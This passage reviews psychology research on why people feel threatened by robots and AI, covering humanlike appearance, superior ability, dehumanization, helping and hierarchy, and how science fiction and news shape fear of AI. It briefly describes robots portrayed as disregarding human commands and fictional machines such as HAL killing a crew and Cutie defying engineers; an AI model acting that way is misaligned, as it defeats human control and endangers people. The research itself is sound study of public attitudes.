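These experiments use two concepts from research on conflict between human groups. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to people's safety, jobs or resources, while an identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct or special. A warehouse worker may expect to lose a job to a machine that looks like a forklift without feeling any less human. A retired poet may feel diminished by a machine that writes poetry, despite having no income to lose to it.

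People react to identity threat from machines much as they react to someone who blurs the boundaries of a human group. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) compares humanlike robots with impostors, such as a self-declared vegetarian who eats meat. Group members tend to treat impostors harshly because they make it less clear what belonging to the group means. A robot that people could mistake for a human might provoke a similar reaction, even though it has no intent to deceive.

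The two threats can be separated in theory, but people who reported one in an American experiment usually reported the other. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) measured realistic threat with statements such as "robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing", and identity threat with statements about robots being "threatening to human uniqueness". The two scores, which measure perceived threat rather than fear, had a correlation of 0.65.

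### Robots that look like people

Ferrari and colleagues tested whether a humanlike appearance is threatening in itself. In their first study, 182 Italians each looked at photographs of one robot, which was a mechanical robot (such as a snake), a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible machinery, or an android built as a copy of a human body. One android was a replica of the novelist Philip K. Dick.

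Participants then rated four statements about the robot on a scale from 1 to 7, including that it "seems to lessen the value of human existence" and would "soon control humans". The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between androids and mechanical robots was about 0.74 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so on average people did not see even the androids as harmful.

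In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, saw all three kinds of robot and also rated how far each blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. The ratings for harm followed the same order, and differences in blurring statistically explained part of the differences in the harm ratings. Ferrari and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people fear androids because they undermine human distinctiveness.

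The order of the steps is uncertain because the students answered both sets of questions in the same sitting. Someone who already disliked androids might have agreed with every negative statement about them. The four statements about harm also mix identity with ordinary danger, since one of them is about using the robot for evil. Another possibility is that people just find androids creepy. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and people suddenly find them repulsive. He called this drop in warmth the uncanny valley.

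### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied ability as well as appearance. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, in which robots cleaned, drove and looked after old people. The film included a one-minute interview with a robot. Half the participants saw Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer, with hair, skin and clothes. The others saw NAO, a plastic humanoid that is clearly a machine. The researchers filmed the two robots to appear the same size and gave them the same recorded voice.

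In one version of each film, the robot and the narrator said the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other version, they said only that the robots could do these things. Afterwards, participants rated the threat from robots in general on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot in the film | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
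| Android, outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid, outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android that claimed to outperform people raised realistic threat by about 0.5 standard deviations and identity threat by about 0.6, compared with the humanoid that made the same claim. When the film made no comparison with people, the two robots received nearly the same ratings. The claim made no significant difference to the humanoid's ratings.

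This result fits neither theory completely. Anders's theory implies that superiority alone should make a machine threatening, and Mazlish's that likeness alone should, but in this experiment people felt more threatened only when the robot was both superior and humanlike. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people see a capable robot as a useful tool under human control if it looks like a machine, but as a competitor if it looks human. They also wonder whether the reaction comes from science fiction films in which androids fight people, which experiments with films can test more directly. The uncanny valley cannot explain the result by itself, because the android's face was just as strange when the android did not boast.

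Ferrari and colleagues had found that appearance mattered even without a claim that the robot was superior. The two studies may disagree because Ferrari and colleagues asked about the robot in the photograph, while Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about robots in general, after all participants had also watched several other robots at work. A strange face could easily change someone's opinion of one android without changing their opinion of robots in general.

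The American result is also fragile. The combined effect of appearance and ability explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in either kind of threat, and the study used only one robot of each type. The 85 people in a pilot study thought the two robots equally capable of the tasks, but were not asked whether they believed either would beat a human. People may not have believed that NAO could beat a human at tennis.

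*The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI and human-AI cooperation* (Cui, Qiao and Liu, 2026), a newer Chinese paper, again found that appearance can count against a machine. Describing an AI in human terms made it seem warmer, which made people more willing to work with it. But when people saw pictures of robots, a more human appearance reduced that willingness, and the size of the reduction depended on whether they felt that AI threatened human distinctiveness. In a separate study in the same paper, a high realistic threat did not change the benefits of a humanlike description. So it matters which human feature a machine has, and a friendly manner may reassure people even if a human face disturbs them.

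### Robots that can refuse

After studying robots' ability, some of the same researchers studied people's control over them. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to people's safety and resources, and to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude towards robots and more often opposed research on them.

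Both kinds of threat helped to explain these attitudes statistically, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. That is understandable, since a robot that ignores an order to stop is dangerous whether or not it threatens anyone's self-image. The experiment can't show whether independence alone would have produced the effect, because the robots in the video could also refuse orders. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, works without supervision but stops when its owner presses the button. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) also connects aversion to autonomous technology with both control over the situation and concerns about human uniqueness.

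Cutie poses both kinds of threat, since it disobeys the engineers and claims to be superior to them. It doesn't look human, though, and the NAO result suggests that readers might mind its superiority more if it did.

### Changing what it means to be human

People can respond to an identity threat by changing the terms of the comparison. A boy who loses every race to his brother may decide that running isn't important and that he is the funnier one. Psychologists call this social creativity. Ferrari and colleagues cite the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan's similar observation that once robots can play chess, people stop thinking of chess as typically human.

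When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. They tested this in *The AI Effect* (2023), using a survey and four experiments with a total of 5,111 participants.

Researchers first drew up a list of twenty human attributes, which Simmons (2023) reproduces in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* People share ten of them with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering and detecting sounds. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents thought humans were better at all twenty, but by a small margin for the shared attributes and a large one for the rest.

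In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Their ratings of logic, language and the other shared attributes were no lower, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to be. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that the pattern held across the experiments, including some in which the comparison group read nothing.

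Santoro and Monin interpret the change as a reaction to a threatened identity. The readers may instead have learned something. If a machine can use logic, then logic is a poor way to tell people from machines, and someone who reads "essential to being human" as "distinctive of human beings" has a good reason to give more weight to love and humour. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

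Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, tried to measure the threat. They used a distinction psychologists often make between two kinds of mental ability, agency (thinking, planning and communicating) and experience (feelings and desires). In their first experiment, 240 Chinese participants were split into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the third read nothing. Participants then rated how essential various kinds of agency are for humans as opposed to robots, from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average was 4.65 after the text about highly capable robots, 5.01 after no text and 5.20 after the text about limited ones.

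In the second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots felt a much stronger threat to human distinctiveness (5.10 against 4.09). They again rated agency as less essential for humans, but their ratings of experience did not change. In the third, with 330 people, the researchers increased the threat directly by telling half the participants that robots' behavior was enough to prove that robots had humanlike agency. This raised the feeling of threat by about 1.4 standard deviations but lowered ratings of agency's importance by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the threat is the cause, even a large increase in it has only a small effect on those ratings.

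The two teams therefore each found half of the same defence. The Stanford participants valued feelings and relationships more but logic no less, while the Chinese participants valued agency less but feelings no more. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* attributes the difference to the study materials. Santoro and Monin's shared attributes include computing and sensing temperatures, which few people had ever considered the essence of humanity, so participants could hardly value them less. Both Chinese groups in the second experiment read about robots, so both may already have valued feelings highly.

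The Chinese rating scale may be a larger problem. Participants rated humans and robots in a single question, so someone who decides that planning matters for robots too will choose a lower number even if their view of human planning hasn't changed. The average ratings also stayed above 4, the midpoint that marked agency as equally essential to humans and robots. The evidence that people downgrade human thinking is therefore weaker than the evidence that they give more weight to love, morality and humour.

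If people retreat to those qualities, they might mind moral criticism from a machine more than criticism of their bodies or their arithmetic. None of these experiments tested that, but it would help explain why Agent Smith, who calls humanity a disease, sounds much more insulting than a robot that objects to human food.

### Thinking less of other people

Kim and McGill (2024) found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that humanlike machines can make people think less of one another, though the research described above suggests that they may also make people value humanity more.

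Kim and McGill's explanation relies on assimilation, a psychological effect in which an example changes how people judge the whole group. People who have just thought about a politician caught up in a scandal, for instance, tend to trust politicians in general a little less. Kim and McGill argue that if a machine seems to have feelings, people begin to treat it as an example of a being with a mind. Because the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, it lowers their idea of what minds, including human ones, are like.

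In the first study, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also slightly more supportive of giving factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, housing them in tiny capsules and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 among those who saw the parkour. The dancing did not increase viewers' desire for power, and in a later study, taking perceived threat into account did not change the result. A humanlike machine may therefore make people think less of each other even if they don't feel threatened by it.

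In that later study, 451 participants watched the same videos and then rated people in general on statements such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores meant that they saw less humanity in others. With an ordinary description of Atlas, the dancing produced more dehumanization than the parkour (3.32 against 2.99). When the description added that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, the result unexpectedly reversed (2.83 for dancing against 3.16 for parkour). Kim and McGill explain this as a contrast effect. People who compare themselves with Michael Jordan feel less athletic, because he is too extreme to be an example of an ordinary player. Similarly, a robot with X-ray vision is so unlike a person that it makes people in general seem more human.

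X-ray vision gives Atlas a strange sense but doesn't make it better at thinking, so this result may not mean that a superintelligent machine would restore people's respect for each other. The third study, with 651 people, is more relevant to intelligence. Participants read about an AI therapist that responded to emotions, an AI that made complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarized surveys. The therapist increased dehumanization slightly (3.12, against 2.86 for the survey program). The diagnostic AI scored 2.92, so great cognitive ability had no significant effect on people's view of humanity.

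In the fourth study, Kim and McGill tested the effect with a real choice. Some of the 280 participants read that AI could understand human emotions astonishingly well, and the rest read that it still could not. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who had read that AI understood emotions rated AI at 41, compared with 27 in the other group, and the average person at 78, compared with 83. The gap narrowed mostly because they rated AI higher. All participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. About 65 per cent of those who had read that AI understood emotions chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others.

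These effects are mostly small, and a gift card is an indirect measure of respect for warehouse workers. They also don't contradict the AI Effect, because someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still see an unfamiliar cashier as rather shallow.

### Helping others and ranking them

A shared threat might bring people together. In 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported in *American Psychologist* that thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced against other races and religions. They suggested that robots remind people of what all humans have in common.

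Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, concluded from eight studies that people who feel more threatened by robots are less inclined to help others. The researchers attribute this to collective anxiety, or worry about the future of one's whole group. In an experiment with 400 people, the threat reduced willingness to help outsiders but not members of the participant's own group. In another, with 270 people, it mainly affected those who tend to compare themselves with people they consider less moral. The last study measured behavior by asking 161 people to write letters of encouragement to people in need, and the threat again reduced helping.

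An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), explains why robots might divide people when some other dangers unite them. People cooperate against a danger when they think that they have enough resources to deal with it and that it affects everyone equally. Robots seem to make jobs scarcer, and they threaten some workers far more than others. This explanation is reasonable, but Jackson and his colleagues also studied robots in the workplace and found the opposite, so the kind of danger can't fully explain the disagreement.

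The largest of the eight studies is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It compares the attitudes of 27,901 Europeans with an index of charitable behavior, and more threat goes with less giving. But the index has one value for each country, so all 1,004 French respondents have the same score, and the comparison rests on only 28 countries. Threat and giving correlate at about -0.13 or -0.06, depending on how the researchers combine the questions on threat, while national income and giving correlate at 0.81. The researchers took income into account, but the experiments are better evidence that the threat itself makes a difference.

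Feng Yu and Liying Xu, two of the three researchers, also worked on *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, which reports three studies with 1,128 people. They started from the theory that people who lose control over their own lives look for order elsewhere. A strict hierarchy provides order because everyone knows who instructs whom.

*As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal social structures* (Dolan, 2026) describes three studies. In the first, 270 people read an article suggesting either that robots would replace human labour or that they were a fad. Those who read about replacement felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred a stricter hierarchy. In the second, 400 people read the same articles, but half of them then wrote about a time when they had been in control. For that half, the threat of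 replacement did not increase the preference for hierarchy. In the third, 458 people watched robots either succeed or struggle at tasks such as opening doors. Watching robots succeed made hierarchy more attractive to people who had read that society was disorderly and unprepared for AI, but not to those who had read that good laws were in place.

The last result fits appraisal theory, since good laws may make people feel better able to cope. All the participants were Chinese, though, and Yu points out that Chinese culture accepts unequal ranks more readily than many Western societies do. Wanting stricter ranks among people is also an odd response to the worry that machines will rank above them.

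### What the experiments leave out

Most of the research on threat used photographs or short videos of robots, and much of it came before capable chatbots were common. Santoro and Monin ran their experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools daily still feel threatened by AI's progress. Familiarity might well reduce the threat. Ferrari and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 24 people met an android in person, and 45 of their 70 comments about it included something positive. But people who use a chatbot daily see for themselves what it can do better than they can, while people who watch a four-minute film are only told about it.

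A chatbot also doesn't fit the categories of these experiments. It has no face or body, so on appearance alone it should be even less threatening than NAO. But it can talk about grief, tell jokes and give moral advice, which are close to several attributes that Santoro and Monin's participants considered distinctively human. An experiment that varied a chatbot's conversation as carefully as Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied a robot's face could show whether human-like conversation is threatening too. Experiments could also test a wider range of abilities, since beating people at tennis and chess is much less than surpassing them at nearly everything.

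The android in the American film boasted but did not insult anyone. An experiment that Aaron Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2019 came closer to the scene in the stories. A humanoid robot called Pepper played a strategy game against 40 people, praising some and telling others that they played terribly. Both groups improved with practice, but the people it criticized scored lower. The robot insulted each person's play, not the human race. One player disliked the remarks but said he couldn't blame the robot, because somebody had programmed it to make them.

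## What films and stories do to people's fear of AI

Several research teams have tested whether science fiction makes the public afraid of AI. They mostly found weaker effects than many writers on AI assume, and some effects in the opposite direction. Ed Finn, who runs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, warned in the New York Times that it is dangerous to think of AI as rogue machines, because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make". *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?* (Korać, 2024) starts from the assumption that films about an intelligence explosion help to create an irrational fear of technology.

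### How a story might change someone's mind

Researchers usually explain fiction's influence by one of two mechanisms. The communication scholar George Gerbner proposed the first, cultivation, in the 1970s. He argued that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to believe that the real world resembles what they see on it. Television drama contained far more violence than most neighbourhoods, so he expected heavy viewers to overestimate their own chance of being attacked. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. Someone who has watched robots rebel for twenty years may come to think rebellion is normal for robots, even if no single film persuaded them.

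Transportation means being so absorbed in a story that one loses track of one's surroundings. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. This is probably because people following a plot don't stop to argue with it. For example, someone wondering whether the heroine of *The Terminator* will survive is unlikely to ask why a defence computer would try to kill everyone.

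Cultivation takes years, so researchers mostly study it by asking people about their viewing habits. Transportation can happen in one evening, which makes it easier to test in an experiment. Neither mechanism necessarily produces fear, because the effect depends on what happens in the stories. A child who grows up with R2-D2 from *Star Wars* might learn to expect loyalty from robots.

Science fiction may also persuade people less than other fiction does, because so much of it is obviously invented. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, cites experiments by the psychologist David Rapp in which people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from a more ordinary story. A frightening film can even make people want a technology it portrays as dangerous. According to David Kirby, who studies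 science in the cinema, the 1992 horror film *The Lawnmower Man* helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality.

### Who watches and who is afraid

The Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual poll, offers some evidence for the common belief that films and stories make people more afraid of AI. Most of the 1,541 adults surveyed in May 2015 answered its four questions about robots and AI, which Kieslich and colleagues later set out to improve on. People who watched more science fiction tended to be slightly more afraid, with a correlation of only 0.06. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in fear that viewing habits could predict, which was about 0.4 per cent.

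Other fears were much better predictors of the fear of AI and robots, which had a correlation of 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment. Education mattered somewhat too, with university graduates averaging 1.75 on the scale from 1 to 4 and people who had stopped at high school averaging 2.06. Women, older people and those with lower incomes were also slightly more afraid. The question about viewing grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a frequent viewer might never have seen a film about a robot.

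Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) found the opposite when they asked about robot films in particular. For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, they gave 287 people a list of twelve films, half with generally positive portrayals of robots and half with negative ones. The more of these films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes to robots were. The correlation was -0.28, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation. When Riek and colleagues looked at each film separately, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which all have sympathetic machines, made a significant difference. People who had seen them felt slightly better about robots. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* made no significant difference.

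Almost half of these people were at a London warehouse for an immersive film event, which turned out to be a screening of *Blade Runner*. They are hardly typical of the public. Riek and colleagues also concede that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, report a similar pattern among 379 people aged 60 to 86. Participants listed up to three films they remembered with robots in them, and those who listed more were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this seemed to hold whether the robots were friendly or threatening, although people who remembered sympathetic or humanlike robots had more positive attitudes. But all 379 participants named at least one film (160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three), so the study included nobody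 who remembered none. Remembering films is also different from having watched them, since someone with a good memory or an interest in robots will list more.

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 that combined three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support in March or how it changed by the autumn.

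Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the defence system that starts the film's war. About 13 per cent mentioned danger, but only 56 people, or 3 per cent, said that AI would take over or end the world. Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to mention danger, and people who thought of a film were no less supportive of AI.

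Watching science fiction seemed to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who didn't watch the genre (2.89 against 2.30). Fans who often talked about technology with friends and family were much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made menacing films seem exaggerated, but that those films were also the most interesting to talk about. This is plausible, but the combinations together explained less than one additional per cent of the variation in support.

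None of these surveys can show what films do to people, because enthusiasts may seek out robot films and anxious people may watch more television of every kind. Interviewing people twice rules out some of these explanations. But someone who had watched science fiction since childhood would already have felt most of its effects by March 2020, so comparing March with September could easily miss them.

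The surveys also measured different things: fear in one, negative attitudes in another, anxiety in a third and support for research in a fourth. Researchers can even disagree about whether a film is friendly or hostile. Riek and colleagues put *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, among the negative portrayals, while Brewer and colleagues cite its robots as examples of helpful and sometimes heroic machines.

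### Meeting a robot after a story

People choose what they watch, a problem Martina Mara and Markus Appel avoided by handing out a story themselves. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) describes their experiment, in which 75 people met Telenoid, a puppet-sized humanlike robot that reproduces a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Before the meeting, some participants read a short story with Telenoid as the main character, some read a factual leaflet about it, and the rest read nothing.

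OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) adds that the experiment took place in an Austrian technology museum, that visitors were randomly assigned what to read, and that the operator didn't know what each visitor had read. Those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did. They also felt more comfortable with it and thought more highly of it. Since the leaflet was about Telenoid too, hearing about the robot beforehand cannot by itself explain the difference.

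The readers of the story also saw Telenoid as more human, and this statistically explained why they found it less eerie. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which a more human appearance made robots more threatening. If Telenoid sits in Mori's uncanny valley, a story that makes it seem more like a person could move it past the valley. Eeriness is also different from a threat to one's job or special status, and Telenoid is a poor test of such threats because a person was speaking through it the whole time.

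Appel, Mara and others then ran an experiment with an entire film. They recruited 65 people from introductory social science classes and used the results of 56, who were mostly women and on average 21 years old. They randomly assigned 29 of them to watch *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he is building a time machine. Both are science fiction films from 2012 with similar lengths and ratings, but only the first is about a robot.

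Afterwards the participants said how clear an idea they had of robots that help old people, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one for themselves or their relatives. They answered the same questions online about sixteen days later.

| Effect of *Robot & Frank*, compared with the other film (scales from 1 to 5) | Straight after the film | About 16 days later |
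|---|---|---|
| Clearer idea of care robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film made people's idea of a care robot much clearer, and this effect had hardly faded two weeks later. The small differences in willingness could easily be due to chance. With so few people, though, the film's true effect on willingness just after viewing could be anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

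Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. People with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that such robots fitted their principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the film was randomly assigned, so the later links in this chain are correlations, and liking the idea of a care robot may make people feel that they understand it better. If the indirect path is real, something else must have partly cancelled it out, since the overall effect was close to zero. Appel and colleagues suggest that some people may have disliked the idea more once they understood what a robot carer would do.

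Absorption in the films explains little of the effect. Participants were equally absorbed in both films, and those who were more absorbed in *Robot & Frank* did not show a stronger effect.

### Killer robots and rebels

Activists who want to ban autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents complain that the phrase uses science fiction to scare people. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half answered one about "killer robots". Another question compared dry military language with "lethal robots".

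The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons whatever Carpenter called them, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them. She concluded that activists were drawing on a worry people already had. With 500 people in each group, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but not the large effect that critics of the phrase had in mind.

Carpenter and Kevin Young later ran an experiment with another 1,000 Americans, which they summarized for the political science site Good Authority. They again varied the label, and they also asked participants which of several popular films and series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half the participants answered this question before the ones on autonomous weapons, so they were reminded of the films before giving their opinions, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder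 had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

In Young and Carpenter's study, people who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and a reminder of the films strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter did not randomize how many films people had seen, so fans' greater opposition may have other causes. They did assign the reminder at random, which makes its effect better evidence that thinking of films can affect fans' opinions. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. When participants explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or military reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

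Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed out that American films and series portray armed robots in very different ways, and that uprisings are only one of them. She was more interested in why the image of an uprising had become so prominent in politics, and suspected that people were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

Pictures of hostile machines may have more effect when someone explains how to interpret them. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by several members of their team, that paired images with short arguments. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing machines such as Skynet with a warning that AI could get out of control, and highest among those who saw friendly helper robots with an argument that AI would benefit society.

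Dystopian stories can also affect people in ways that have little to do with fear. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments on dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. They found no evidence that these stories make people trust politics less or feel powerless. In all three experiments, however, people who had just encountered a dystopian story were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. These stories are mainly about oppressive governments, so the result may not apply to stories about machines. But *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films are also about rebels, so they might make some viewers more willing to fight.

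### Vivid nightmares and vague hopes

The experiments measure attitudes towards robots and weapons that researchers chose. Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, of Corvinus University in Budapest, instead asked students to imagine futures of their own. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), they interviewed thirty students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another thirty in the winter of 2024–25. All were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering. Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

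Students easily imagined bad futures, with burning cities, machine dictators and people with nothing left to do, much like the uprisings and obsolescence that Cave and Dihal found in fiction. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one just answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and general, such as better healthcare, or robots that would cook and wash the dishes. These were mostly improvements to the lives they already had, whereas the bad futures involved changes to the whole of society.

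Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that films give people plots and characters for disasters but very few for a good society with AI. Fifty of the sixty students brought up science fiction without being asked, although only fifteen said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them had still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People can also pick up these plots from jokes, memes and conversation.

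Most students still didn't treat the films as predictions. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The others thought it exaggerated something true, and several pointed out that films need conflict to attract viewers. They expected milder versions of the problems, such as people depending too much on machines. Those who accepted that something like the films might happen usually thought it was a hundred or two hundred years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films relentlessly gloomy, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

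People can imagine an AI disaster vividly without expecting one, because imagining and expecting draw on different information. A student asked to describe such a disaster can quickly borrow the villain, the rebels and the ruined city from *The Matrix*. To say whether it will happen, the student also has to think about real machines, the news and why studios make such films.

The *Robot & Frank* experiment, which used random assignment, had a similar result. Watching the film one evening made it much easier for people to picture a care robot but did not measurably change whether they wanted one. This supports a limited version of the claim about imagination, that a story can help people picture a technology without changing their opinion of it.

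The larger claim, that films cause the gap, is harder to establish. Good futures may be hard to describe whatever people watch, because they often consist of things that don't happen, and a cured disease is harder to picture than a burning city. Vicsek and Pinter could not compare their students with people unfamiliar with these films, since even those who avoided the genre knew its plots. They also didn't ask about another subject, such as medicine or the climate, which would have shown whether the gap is peculiar to AI. Their sample of sixty students in one city was not representative.

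Experience with AI may be reducing the influence of films. In the first set of interviews, many students had never used anything more advanced than Siri, and films were often their only source of ideas about AI. Students in the second set had used ChatGPT and similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Using these programs made the films less believable to some of them, but others thought the films might not be so far-fetched if a program could already converse so fluently.

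Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A reader of Duck of Minerva had raised the same worry about the phrase "killer robots", and Carpenter replied that her test had found little effect in either direction. The students' belief that a machine takeover is two centuries away may matter more, because people seldom act on dangers they think are that distant. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicts the singularity for 2045, when these students will be in their forties.

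### Lovable, hostile and contemptuous machines

*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that the effect of science fiction depends heavily on context. The type of machine is probably important. The story about Telenoid and the film about Frank's robot both made an unfamiliar machine easier to accept or understand, and the surveys link sympathetic robots to better attitudes. This is reasonably good evidence that a likeable robot doesn't frighten people, and some evidence that it reassures them.

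There is very little evidence about how stories with hostile machines affect people. Appel and colleagues warn that a film in which dangerous technology punishes human arrogance might have produced more negative results. None of these experiments showed people a whole film about a murderous machine and then measured their fear of AI. The evidence that such films do little harm comes from surveys that found no connection and from experiments with labels and reminders, which are much weaker than a whole film. So the common belief that these films make people fear AI could still be right about *The Terminator*, at least for a few days after someone sees it.

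People may remember a film for something other than its robot's character, and someone who loves the robot can still be appalled by what has happened to the humans. *Wall-E*, whose hero is a lonely, devoted little robot, was one of the three films associated with warmer attitudes in London. But one of the students in Budapest used it to illustrate a terrible future in which machines do everything and people sit at home feeling useless.

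No study here separately tests the effect of a machine's contempt for people. The six hostile films on the London list vary in how much contempt their machines show. The Terminator hardly speaks. HAL, the computer in *2001*, blames a fault on "human error" but remains courteous while it kills the crew. *The Matrix*, which has the best-known list of human frailties in film, was not one of the six. If viewers of *The Terminator* were more afraid, the killing would be enough to explain it.

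To find out whether contempt matters, researchers would need versions of one scene that differ in only two ways. The machine would either harm people or leave them alone, and it would either tell them how inferior they are or say something neutral of the same length. Comparing the two harmless versions would show whether the insult alone frightens people. Asimov's "Reason" would provide most of the script, since Cutie insults the engineers at length and never hurts them. The researchers would also have to ask participants how angry or amused they were, because Donovan felt humiliated by Cutie and many readers have laughed at the story.

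## What news coverage and expert warnings do to people's fear of AI

People can dismiss a murderous computer in a film as fiction, but they expect the news to be true, so a newspaper that reports a similar danger might frighten them more. In the New York Times, though, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one between 1986 and 2016, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles from those years and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate its optimism and mark any specific hopes and fears.

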